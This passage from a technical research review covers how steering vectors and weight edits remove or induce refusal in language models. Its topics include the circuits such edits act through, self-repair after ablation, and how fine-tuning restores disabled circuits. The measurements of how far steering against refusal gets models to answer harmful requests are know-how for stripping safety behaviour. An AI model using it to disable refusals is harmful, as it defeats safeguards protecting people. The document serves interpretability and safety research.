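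They did this for harmful and harmless prompts, using both the steered and unsteered answers as the text, and kept only prompts where steering flipped the outcome. Dropping the positions where both runs agree excludes those where steering shifts the probabilities without changing the top token. As a check, they repeated the search for Gemma and Llama with a measure that uses the whole distribution over tokens, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as the original ones.

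### A tenth of the connections

With unsteered values as the baseline, these are the smallest circuits that reached a faithfulness of 0.85:

| Model | Edges after the steering layer | Edges in the circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

The edges outside the circuit had a faithfulness near zero on their own. In Gemma and Llama, random circuits twice the size had a faithfulness below 0.1. The effect is concentrated, but 16,100 edges are still too many to interpret one by one.

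These scores come from text that Cheng and colleagues fed to the model token by token. When a model writes freely, a small early error could change the rest of the answer. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports a stricter test of whether a circuit of 8,000 edges, 4% of the candidates, could carry the effect of steering against refusal through whole answers. On 64 prompts not used to find the circuit, the model refused 98% of the time without steering and 3% with it. When the steering could act only through the circuit, the model refused 9% of the time. Steering through a random circuit of matched size had no effect, and blocking the real circuit brought refusal back to 98%.

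So the circuit is both nearly sufficient and necessary for that steering to work. But the model may use a different circuit when it refuses without steering, and *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* does not claim otherwise. This gap matters for studying recovery, because a model that starts refusing again after fine-tuning does so with no steering vector present.

### Different vectors, one route

For Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues trained two more vectors at the same layer as the difference-of-means vector, one to make the desired answers more probable and the other on pairs of desired and undesired answers. The three vectors point in rather different directions, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more, as a share of the smaller circuit. Each vector also kept most of its effect when it could act only through a circuit found for another.

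One possible reason is that the vectors are more alike than they look, since two random vectors of 3,072 numbers, the width of Llama's stream, typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Cheng and colleagues could also set most entries of a vector to zero (about 85% in Gemma and 96% in Llama) and keep most of its effect, and the remaining entries coincided across the three vectors more often than they would by chance. Much of the rest may have little effect on later layers. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many geometrically distinct vectors change behaviour in the same way, in tests on two models and five traits.

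The training data are a less interesting explanation for some of the agreement between the vectors. Cheng and colleagues took their examples of compliance with harmful requests from answers the model had given under the difference-of-means vector, so the other two vectors were trained partly on that vector's output. Training them on independently written answers would have been a stronger test.

If the finding holds, it limits what we can learn about recovery by comparing circuits. Suppose that refusal returns after fine-tuning and runs through the old downstream circuit. Fine-tuning might have restored the old direction, or it might have created a new one, with a cosine similarity of 0.10 to the old, that feeds the same circuit. The edges would look much the same in both cases, so telling them apart would also require measuring the activations along the old direction.

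### What a head copies and where it looks

The QK and OV circuits that Elhage and colleagues distinguish enter a head's output at token i as separate factors:

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

The QK circuit compares a query from token i with a key from each token j to set the attention weights Aᵢⱼ, which sum to 1 over j. W_OV combines the matrix that reads values from the residual stream with the one that writes the result back. Steering could change the weights A, the content xⱼ, or both.

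To find out which parts carry the effect of steering, Cheng and colleagues interfered with one part at a time while the steered model wrote its answers. To test the QK circuit, they ran the model without steering on the text so far, stored its attention weights, and used them in the steered run to generate the next token. They repeated this for each token. They froze the values in the same way. In two narrower tests, they subtracted the steering vector from the input to either the values or the MLPs. This removes the vector's direct effect on those parts, but not its indirect effect through earlier components.

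The table shows how much of the steering effect each intervention destroyed. The first figure in each cell is for steering that induces refusal of harmless requests, and the second is for steering that suppresses refusal of harmful ones.

| Intervention | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze attention weights (QK) | 3% / 6% | 11% / 15% | 5% / 13% | 8.83% |
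| Freeze values (OV) | 57% / 74% | 96% / 60% | 47% / 50% | 64.00% |
| Subtract the vector from value inputs | 35% / 60% | 86% / 38% | 17% / 46% | 47.00% |
| Subtract the vector from MLP inputs | 29% / 23% | 50% / 76% | 60% / 33% | 45.17% |

Steering a model towards or away from refusal thus works mostly by changing the information that attention heads carry from the tokens they attend to, rather than changing which tokens they attend to. The edge scores are consistent with this. None of the highest-scoring edges in Gemma go into queries or keys, compared with about 8% in Llama and 6% in Qwen. Such edges are more common in the full circuits, making up over 40% of the edges in Llama and Qwen, but most of them have low scores.

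The averages obscure a difference between inducing and suppressing refusal. In Llama, inducing refusal depended mainly on the values, while suppressing it depended more on the direct route into the MLPs. In Qwen, the MLPs mattered more for inducing refusal. Suppressing refusal is evidently not just the reverse of inducing it, so a map of how steering removes refusal may not fully show how it comes back.

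### Why the attention weights matter so little

Part of the result follows from the way Cheng and colleagues steer. They add the same vector to every token, and since the attention weights sum to 1, the head's output becomes

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV(xⱼ + s) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ + W_OV s

The last term points in the same direction whichever tokens the head attends to, though normalisation changes its length from token to token. Cheng and colleagues call it the steering value vector. They compared these vectors with the model's output vocabulary and found that one head in Gemma promotes words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding", and another promotes the beginnings of "wouldn't" and "don't". This method gave interpretable words even for a steering vector that looked meaningless when they compared it with the vocabulary directly. However, they picked the words by hand from each head's top 20, and the full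 lists also contain a lot of noise.

The uniform shift also cancels out of much of the QK circuit. Write the score between tokens i and j as xᵢᵀMxⱼ, where M combines the query and key matrices. With s added to both tokens, the score is

xᵢᵀMxⱼ + sᵀMxⱼ + xᵢᵀMs + sᵀMs

The last two terms are the same for every j, and attention weights depend only on differences between scores, so they cancel. Only sᵀMxⱼ can change where the head attends. Normalisation and the encoding of token positions make the cancellation inexact, and after the first steered layer the shift is no longer uniform. Still, a vector added to every token has fewer ways to change attention than a vector added to one token. That may be why Wang and colleagues, whose vector for risky choices was added at a fixed position, traced part of its effect to attention.

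Steering can change attention even when its intended effect does not depend on that change. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) found that vectors added along the whole sequence in Gemma 2 2B sharply reduced attention among the instruction tokens. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) studies a kind of steering applied to the queries and attributes the resulting loss of general ability to rerouted attention. Freezing the attention weights might therefore leave refusal steering almost intact and even prevent some of its side effects.

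For other tasks, steering works mainly through attention patterns. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) examined looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, on problems that require several hops through a graph. In a model called Ouro, full steering produced 251 correct answers out of 256, and the unsteered model got none. Patching only the steered attention patterns into the unsteered run produced 248 correct answers, while patching only the values produced none. In this task, steering had to change which positions the model attended to next, while a refusal mostly requires different content from the same positions. The OV result should probably not be extended to a new behaviour without testing it there.

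Steering can still affect attention through the text the model writes, even when the attention weights are frozen. The stored weights come from an unsteered run on the steered model's text, and once that text contains "I cannot", even an unsteered model will attend to it. This matters more in models that reason in writing before they answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that such models refuse through both the residual stream and the written reasoning, and that the reasoning partly resists steering unless the model is allowed to rewrite it. Cheng and colleagues ran Qwen 3 8B with its reasoning switched off, so their map does not cover the effect of written reasoning.

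### Vectors trained for reasoning

Similar evidence comes from a very different behaviour, solving maths problems. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze two models and trained only steering vectors, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training vectors in all layers raised mean accuracy on six benchmarks from 14.3% to 42.9%, close to the 43.8% reached by training every weight. To see how this worked, they also trained a vector in one layer at a time.

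The vector at the last layer reached 29.4%, largely by making "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Appending "To" to each prompt produced about three quarters of that gain. The vector one layer earlier, which had only the last layer to pass through, reached 36.9%. More than half of its gain remained when it skipped that layer's attention. Feeding it to one head's values restored the rest of the gain, while feeding it to any head's queries or keys did little. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 70% of the gain remained without attention, but no single head accounted for the rest.

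This fits the OV result, but the test is narrow because a head in the final layer that attends to different positions can affect the output only directly. In a middle layer, the same shift could change the input to dozens of later components, but Sinii and colleagues did not trace the middle-layer vectors to individual components.

Sinii and colleagues followed how the shift from each vector spreads through later layers, and found that it soon became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for those layers. Evidently, a steering signal can still affect a late layer while barely registering along that layer's own steering direction. Someone looking for a revived refusal signal should therefore measure it close to where it enters the residual stream, because a low reading in later layers doesn't prove that it is absent. At two layers, Sinii and colleagues also trained vectors perpendicular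 to the original. These performed worse, which fits poorly with the finding that many distinct vectors are equivalent.

### Moving vectors between related checkpoints

Sinii and colleagues' last experiment bears most directly on what survives fine-tuning. They took vectors trained in one model and put them into a related model with a different training history: a base model, its instruction-tuned version, or one trained further on mathematics. In the table, 1 means the transferred vectors helped as much as vectors trained in the recipient model, and 0 means they did not help.

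| Family | Base to instruct | Instruct to base | Base to maths | Maths to base | Maths to instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.74 | −0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.28 | – | – | – |

Most transfers kept part of the benefit, and Sinii and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning largely preserves the underlying directions. "Partly preserves" may be more accurate, since most values in the table are below 0.4. The negative value means little, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained only three points from its own vectors and lost one point with the borrowed ones. The Llama result of 0.74 depends on the prompt format. It comes from a test in which the instruct model used the base model's format. With the format used for the instruct model in the main experiments, the borrowed vectors left accuracy almost unchanged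 (11.7% against 11.8%).

When a steering vector transfers successfully, the recipient model must still have the mechanism that turns the vector into better answers. It is therefore plausible that the downstream pathway for refusal also survives a round of SFT, and that recovered refusal could use it. But nobody had trained these recipients to counteract the vectors, whereas SFT on refusals trains a model to counteract a refusal ablation.

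### The components that write the direction

Cheng and colleagues' map begins at the steering layer, so it leaves out the earlier components that put the refusal signal into the stream. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) studied these earlier components in four models in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*. They removed the part along the refusal direction from the outputs of individual attention layers and MLPs, which has the same effect as projecting it out of those components' output matrices. They then discarded components one by one for as long as the steering still worked. Between 28% and 48% of the earlier components were enough to produce 88% to 101% of the full effect.

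Siu and colleagues also ran the opposite test, which is more informative about recovery. When they removed the direction only from the components they had discarded, two of the models still refused almost as often as before, giving harmful answers to 1.6% and 3.3% of requests. In those models, the selected components can therefore sustain refusal while the others write nothing along the direction. If fine-tuning revives the old signal, it may not have to do so in every component, and the selected ones would be the first place to look for small new rows along d. In the same test, Mistral Small and Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to 17.8% and 34.6% of requests. Siu and colleagues take this as a sign of greater redundancy, which could give fine-tuning more places to begin reviving the signal.

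### From an added vector to an edited model

The downstream maps show which later components respond to a refusal direction, so they provide a pre-fine-tuning circuit for comparison. Applying them to Glass and colleagues' models requires some care, because adding a vector and editing weights change the residual stream differently.

With a projection, the size of the change varies from token to token. If the change at token j is cⱼd, the output of a head that reads it changes by

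(Σⱼ Aᵢⱼcⱼ) W_OV d

The direction of the change, W_OV d, is again fixed, but its size now depends on the head's attention weights. Suppose a partial ablation has left a signal of 5 on one token and none on another. A head that gives the first token a weight of 0.1 passes on 0.5. If fine-tuning raises the weight to 0.9, the head passes on 4.5, nine times as much, even though no output matrix has changed. The cancellation in the QK circuit also fails when the change varies between tokens. Attention weights might therefore matter more in an edited model than one would infer from the figure of 8.83%, at least in Qwen3-14B and SOLAR, where the ablation was partial.

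The edit also acts in every layer, so it limits or removes what later components write along d, whereas a vector added at one layer leaves those contributions in place. An edge that matters in Cheng and colleagues' circuits may therefore carry much less of the effect in an edited model, and a map of an edited model before fine-tuning would be a better baseline.

Finally, none of these maps shows how training changes the route. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) offers a hint by tracing how a model detects a concept, such as bread, that researchers inserted into its activations. The study used learned features, which are finer units than heads or MLPs, and one feature in layer 45 played a leading part. When the researchers also added a bias vector they had trained, this feature became less active, and more of the effect ran through layers 58 to 61, partly through features that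 had not appeared before. The pattern was consistent across all 28 concepts tested. If one trained vector can redirect a steering effect this far, fine-tuning every weight presumably could too.

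## Compensation that happens without any training

When researchers disable part of a language model, later parts often offset some of the loss within the same forward pass, without any training. This kind of rerouting is called self-repair, and it may already happen in a steered model before anyone fine-tunes it.

An example with invented numbers shows why researchers should measure self-repair first. Suppose that on a harmful request, refusal leads compliance by 4 logits. An edit removes 7 logits of support for refusal, and self-repair restores 2. Refusal now trails by 1, so the model complies, and fine-tuning needs to add only a little over 1 logit to bring refusal back. Without self-repair, it would need to add more than 3. Anyone who compared the fine-tuned model only with the original would also credit training with the 2 logits that self-repair had already restored. Glass and colleagues'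 edited models rarely refused, so self-repair clearly did not preserve refusal, but a refusal rate doesn't show how close the models came to refusing when they complied.

Full ablation makes it more likely that self-repair will be confused with a pathway that fine-tuning built around the edit. Once no output matrix can write along the refusal direction d, self-repair has to work through other directions, perhaps by directly raising the logits of words that begin a refusal. A pathway built by fine-tuning would look much the same.

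### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues described an early case of this compensation in GPT-2 small. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, the name movers, help copy the name to the output. When those heads are disabled, eight others, the backup name movers, take over much of the copying. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. "Mary" normally leads "John" by 2.57 logits, and removing the three name movers changes the lead by only 0.28. Removing the name movers and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

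McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in Chinchilla 7B, a larger model, on 1,209 prompts about facts. When they replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on a different prompt, a later attention layer contributed more to the logit of the model's preferred answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logits. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Kevin Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused backup heads.

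Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from narrow tasks to ordinary text. They define self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation. DE is the head's direct effect, meaning what its own output adds to that logit if later components stay as they were. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

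Many late heads showed self-repair on average, in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete, and so noisy that the rest of the model might barely compensate for a head on one token and overcompensate on another. Rushing and Nanda therefore doubted that self-repair had a single clear mechanism, though they identified two contributors.

Normalisation is one source of compensation that needs no training. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions become larger. On average, this offset roughly 30% of the removed head's direct effect, though that figure is only a rough guide.

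The other mechanism is anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, so the net effect is 0.3x. Deleting the early component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x instead of x. The 0.7x difference counts as self-repair, although no other component has taken over the early component's function. A few neurons often accounted for much of the anti-erasure on a given prompt, but they differed between prompts. In the last MLP of Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

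These experiments changed activations, whereas embedded steering changes weights. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) shows that self-repair can follow a weight change too. The researchers rounded the weights of ten name-copying heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit precision, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. Self-repair was weaker in larger models. When the researchers ablated enough heads to remove 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M made up the whole loss, while Pythia-12B was still 0.38 logits down. Glass and colleagues' models are all much larger than Pythia-410M, so self-repair in them might be modest. However, refusal could behave differently from name copying.

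### Treating an ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair has one main explanation, and that earlier researchers missed it because they only deleted components. A deletion gives a single measurement, which cannot distinguish a component that switches on when another fails from one that always responds in proportion to its input.

In one study, four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted. The verdict margin is the logit difference between the right and the wrong verdict. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, called the core, account for 53% to 57% of the total margin.

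Let a(x) be a core neuron's activation on a statement, a(x′) its activation on the partner, m the midpoint between them and Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Setting the neuron to a value v then corresponds to a dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

At λ = 1, the neuron has its normal value. At λ = 0, it has the midpoint of its values on the two statements, so it no longer differs between them. At λ = −1, it has its value on the partner statement.

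This scale shows a problem with setting activations to zero. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so m = 3 and Δ = −2. Setting it to 3 on the true statement gives a dose of 0. Setting it to 0 gives 2(3 − 0)/(−2) = −3, far past the value for a false statement. Here zero ablation adds an exaggerated version of the opposite signal instead of removing the original one. On the false partner, the same intervention gives a dose of +3.

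To see how a later unit r responds, Ahmad and colleagues nest one intervention inside another:

1. They set the core to dose λ on the statement, and to the matching dose on its partner.
2. They record r's activation on the partner in this altered model.
3. They insert that activation into the altered run on the original statement.

The resulting fall in the verdict margin is r's contribution, E_r(λ). It is positive if r supports the right verdict and negative if r opposes it. The core has the same dose with and without the inserted activation, so its own effect on the margin cancels out. For doses between −1 and 1, they find that roughly

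E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is r's contribution when the core carries no information about the verdict, and γ_r is how strongly the core's signal changes that contribution. Units with a positive γ are relays, which pass the core's signal on, and units with a negative γ are counterweights, whose contribution rises as the core's signal weakens.

### One counterweight in Mistral

A neuron in the last layer of Mistral-7B, number 8773, writes in favour of the word "false". Its fitted values are own = −0.393 and γ = −0.398, so the line gives −0.393 − 0.398 = −0.791 in the intact model. The table compares the line with what Ahmad and colleagues measured:

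| Dose λ | Line | Measured, true statements | Measured, false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −0.791 | −0.771 | −0.748 |
| −1 (signal inverted) | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.050 |
| −3 | 0.801 | 1.088 | 1.240 |
| −7 | 2.393 | 1.438 | 1.732 |

In the intact model, the neuron lowers the correct verdict's lead by about 0.76 logits. Inverting the core's signal removes this effect. Comparing only these two states would make the difference of about 0.8 logits look like compensation, when the neuron has only stopped lowering the lead.

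Ahmad and colleagues fitted the line partly to the first two rows, so their close match proves little. The doses ½ and −½ are a fairer test because they were measured after the fitting. At those doses, the neuron differed from the prediction by no more than about 2% of its full range. Beyond −1 the line fails, first predicting too little and then far too much.

### How far the law holds

Of the 81 later units that the core could affect, 68 passed the test: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. To pass, a unit only needs a slope γ that differs reliably from zero, so some of the 68 don't follow a line very well. For one of them, which has the second-steepest slope in Mistral, the line's predictions at the new doses were no better than a constant. Overall, the lines predicted fairly well at the new doses, with R² (the share of the variation they account for) between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the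 model.

However, the new doses all lay between doses already used for fitting, and interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the responses with about a quarter of the line's squared error. The data therefore show a smooth, roughly proportional response. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these units, but it doesn't establish that the response is exactly linear.

Ahmad and colleagues chose the units because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about models in general. They tested these units on one task, at one answer token. They also tried the method on the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads the core could reach followed the law. All seven had negative slopes, and five were on Kevin Wang and colleagues' list of backup name movers.

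The weights partly predict the size of γ, without running the model. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction the core writes aligns with the directions each later unit reads. The rank correlation between this alignment and the size of γ was 0.55 to 0.82. The same comparison with a refusal direction could list the units most likely to respond to an edit. But the alignment gives only a ranking. It does not distinguish counterweights from relays, and it misses effects that run through attention patterns.

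The same units also compensated in the pretrained versions of the four models, but to a different degree. At the largest dose, the contributions of Mistral's neuron 8773 on true and false statements summed to 1.65 in the pretrained model and 3.00 in the instruction-tuned one. Post-training can apparently strengthen compensation without moving it to other units, so a map of a base model is a poor substitute for a map of the model that will be fine-tuned.

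### Does ablation recruit anything new?

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ablation releases opposition that was already there and recruits nothing new. The earlier reading was that a backup takes over when the main component fails. In one sense the newer reading must be right, because the weights stay fixed during a forward pass and every component is a fixed function of its input. The interesting question is whether the responding components were opposing the behaviour or silent before the ablation.

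Some clearly opposed it, like the neuron in Mistral. Gupta and colleagues estimated how much this kind of release contributes to self-repair in GPT-2 XL. After they ablated ten name-copying heads, self-repair amounted to 0.97 logits. Heads that normally suppress the copied name contributed 0.32 of that by suppressing it less, all other heads and MLPs contributed 0.51, and normalisation contributed the rest. Release probably accounts for more than a third of the total, since the 0.51 may include erasure neurons that also erased less.

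But a unit can have a negative slope without having opposed the behaviour in the intact model. One direction in a layer-22 attention head in Mistral has own = 0.302 and γ = −0.083. On average it contributes about 0.22 to the right verdict in the intact model and 0.39 when the core is inverted. It meets the definition of a counterweight, but most people would call it a backup, because it supports the verdict in both cases and does so more strongly when the core is inverted. For the same reason, the negative slopes of the five backup name movers don't show that those heads were already counteracting the name movers in the intact model.

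Gong and colleagues give the best evidence for silent backups. They prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of single components in the intact model. Their method therefore ablates each candidate head with the name movers present and again with them removed, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked the eight known backups well above most other heads, with an AUC of 0.941 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The best AUC from the intact model alone was 0.665. When they instead removed three other heads that did about as much damage, the AUC dropped to 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. With the name movers removed, freezing the selected heads at their normal output also sharply reduced the model's lead for the right name.

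Ahmad and colleagues concede that a component that activates only under ablation would contradict their account, and that they can't rule out such components. Standing opposition explains their true/false results well but seems too narrow to explain all self-repair.

For refusal, their most useful result may be a limit on what release can do. Under the linear law, if an intervention gives the core the same value on every prompt, later units receive the same core signal on harmful and harmless prompts. Full refusal ablation gives d the same value on every prompt. Released counterweights could then make refusal more likely on all prompts, but any information separating harmful requests from harmless ones would have to come from somewhere other than d. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that release might explain partial recovery after refusal ablation, but nobody has tested this.

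### Recovery in the middle of an answer

A model can also compensate through the text it writes. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards something irrelevant. They took the steering directions from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break activations into learned features, or latents. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while strengthening a latent for body positions. The model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability reasonably well, although the steering was still on.

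McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% it gave a better answer than its first attempt. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved in under 1%. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. These rates depend on the strength of the steering, which the researchers tuned for each latent so that first attempts averaged 30 points out of 100. They counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed a model that drifted back to the topic without saying so.

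They then looked for the internal cause and found 26 latents whose activity differed between answers that matched their prompts and answers that did not. Setting all 26 to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. When random latents with similar activity were zeroed instead, recoveries rose slightly, to 4.2%. Zeroing the 26 latents also worked on 20 new prompts. These latents therefore contribute to the restarts, but about three quarters of the restarts happened without them.

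Much of the effect doesn't require the model to detect the steering internally. McKenzie and colleagues gave the same model, without steering, the opening of a derailed answer. The model restarted the answer in 7% to 13.5% of cases, against 2% to 3% in a comparable steered run, so off-topic text is evidently enough to prompt a correction. It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic afterwards. With steering on, continuations scored 8.7 with no prior text, 30.4 after ordinary on-topic text and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The correction may be better context than a generic passage, or it may engage other mechanisms.

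A model with its refusal direction removed might likewise start to comply, then refuse after writing some harmful text. Measuring only the first token would miss this. This behaviour is probably rare in models as small as Glass and colleagues', and McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering against refusal. But after McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of self-correction, it restarted more often under steering, although a restart was no more likely to succeed.

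### What to measure before fine-tuning

A study of recovery should therefore start with the edited model just before fine-tuning. Researchers would run it and the original model on the same harmful and harmless requests, and record how much each component contributes to refusal in both. They should include components that oppose refusal, which a search for components that support it would miss. Any difference between the two models at this stage is compensation that fine-tuning cannot have caused.

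Gong and colleagues' double ablation should also be run before fine-tuning, with the refusal edit replacing the removal of the name movers. This would reveal dormant backups, which might otherwise look like new components if fine-tuning later strengthened them. Training may also change a backup's role, which is another reason to run the test first. Repeating the measurements with the normalisation factor frozen at its original value would show how much of the apparent compensation is only rescaling. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, but they swapped activations rather than deleting them, so their result may not apply to refusal ablation, which is a deletion.

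One edit strength is not enough, for the same reason that a single deletion is not. Repeating the measurements with partial edits would give a response curve for each component, which researchers could measure again after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had restored the signal along d, a component would be at a different point on the same curve. If it had made the component more sensitive to d, the curve would be steeper, and if refusal now relied on a separate signal, the whole curve would shift. Real changes will probably combine these effects, and the curves may not be straight.

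The baseline should include complete answers as well as first-token scores, to catch refusals that begin halfway through. It should also include results for individual prompts, because self-repair varies so much that an average can hide strong compensation on some prompts and none on others.

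## What fine-tuning does to circuits that already exist

Unlike self-repair, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can strengthen an existing circuit, connect its parts differently or build a new one. In most of the models that researchers have compared before and after fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model still used components that were already there. The findings differ on how much else changed, partly because some studies counted attention heads and others counted the connections between them. None of these models had been steered beforehand, so the studies show what fine-tuning does to an intact circuit, whereas in a steered model an edit has already disrupted the refusal circuit.

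### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studies how Llama-7B tracks which object is in which box. Each prompt puts seven objects in seven lettered boxes ("The apple is in Box F") and ends with a question such as "Box F contains the". Llama-7B named the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Two versions fine-tuned only on arithmetic, Goat-7B (using LoRA) and FLoat-7B (updating every weight), reached 82%.

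To find the circuit, Prakash and colleagues used path patching, which replaces the signal on one route between two components instead of a component's whole output. They then discarded heads that contributed little. This left 72 heads, counting a head again if it works at a second token position, which pass information along in four steps:

1. Five structure readers gather information about the phrase in which the box was first mentioned.
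2. Twenty position detectors bring it to the box letter in the question, where it indicates the object's place in the list.
3. Seven position transmitters carry that place to the last token.
4. Forty value fetchers use it to attend to the right object and copy its name.

The model looks objects up by position. When Prakash and colleagues patched the position heads with activations from a prompt about other boxes, the model tended to name the object at the same place in the list as the other prompt's answer.

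They then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models, setting all other heads to their average output and leaving every MLP running. Faithfulness here is the circuit's accuracy divided by the model's.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Whole model | 72 heads only | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
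| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The old circuit survived, and in the arithmetic models it got better. But it accounts for only 7 of the 16 points that Goat gained, and the other 9 depend on heads outside it. A new search in Goat found a circuit of 175 heads, including 54 of the original 72. Those 54 heads make up 75% of the original circuit and 28% of all the heads that appear in either circuit.

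Prakash and colleagues describe the new circuit as roughly a superset of the old one and conclude that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms. This seems right about function, because the added heads do the same jobs as the old ones. The membership of each group fits the superset description less well. Thirteen of the original value fetchers are missing from Goat's value fetchers, though five of them are among its position transmitters. In FLoat, which was trained on the same data, four of those five are still value fetchers. Training may have given these five heads new roles in Goat, but it seems at least as likely that the search classifies borderline heads inconsistently.

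One result in the paper's appendix complicates the conclusion. When Prakash and colleagues applied Goat's circuit to the original Llama-7B and silenced all other heads, accuracy rose from 66% to 77% without any training. They suspect that some of the silenced heads had been pushing the model away from the right answer. If so, Llama could already do much of what Goat does, and fine-tuning may have helped partly by weakening the effect of those heads. Fine-tuning could similarly bring back refusal by weakening whatever suppresses it.

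### Patching from one model into another

To find out which step of the circuit had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model patching. Ordinary activation patching uses two prompts and one model, while this method uses one prompt and two models:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on a prompt and save the outputs of the chosen heads.
2. Run the original model on the same prompt, but replace the outputs of the same heads with the saved ones.
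3. Compare the patched model's accuracy with that of each model on its own.

Patching the value fetchers alone brought Llama-7B up to the level of the fine-tuned models, and patching the position transmitters also helped substantially. The method works only if both models encode information in much the same way, which was not guaranteed but is plausible when one model started from the other's weights.

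Cross-model patching shows where an improvement is present, but the weights responsible may be further upstream. Value fetchers come last in the chain, so their output reflects every improvement before them. If fine-tuning had changed only the position detectors, the value fetchers would receive better information and attend to the right object more often. Patching their outputs would then transfer the whole gain, even though their own weights had not changed.

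In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied why models abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B". In three of five models, resetting eight attention heads to their outputs without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers. To compare the base and aligned models, they exchanged weights in one experiment and attention patterns in another. In the weight experiment, they copied the base model's query and output weights for the identified heads into the aligned model. It followed hints about as often as before, so the difference between the models had to lie outside those weights.

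For Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, they also had checkpoints from before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which made hints more effective. They ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six layers just below the heads that attend to the hint. This moved the effect of suggested answers 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. Swapping the patterns in random sets of six layers moved it less than 30% of the way, as long as the sets excluded the layers with the main heads. Some earlier control sets for Tulu included the layer with the most important output head, and swapping those moved the effect as much as swapping the chosen layers did.

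So the heads that carried the behaviour stayed in use, and much of the change was in their inputs. If recovered refusal works the same way, patching the outputs of the old refusal components from the recovered model into the steered model would restore refusal, while copying the components' weights would have little effect.

### Stable components and changing connections

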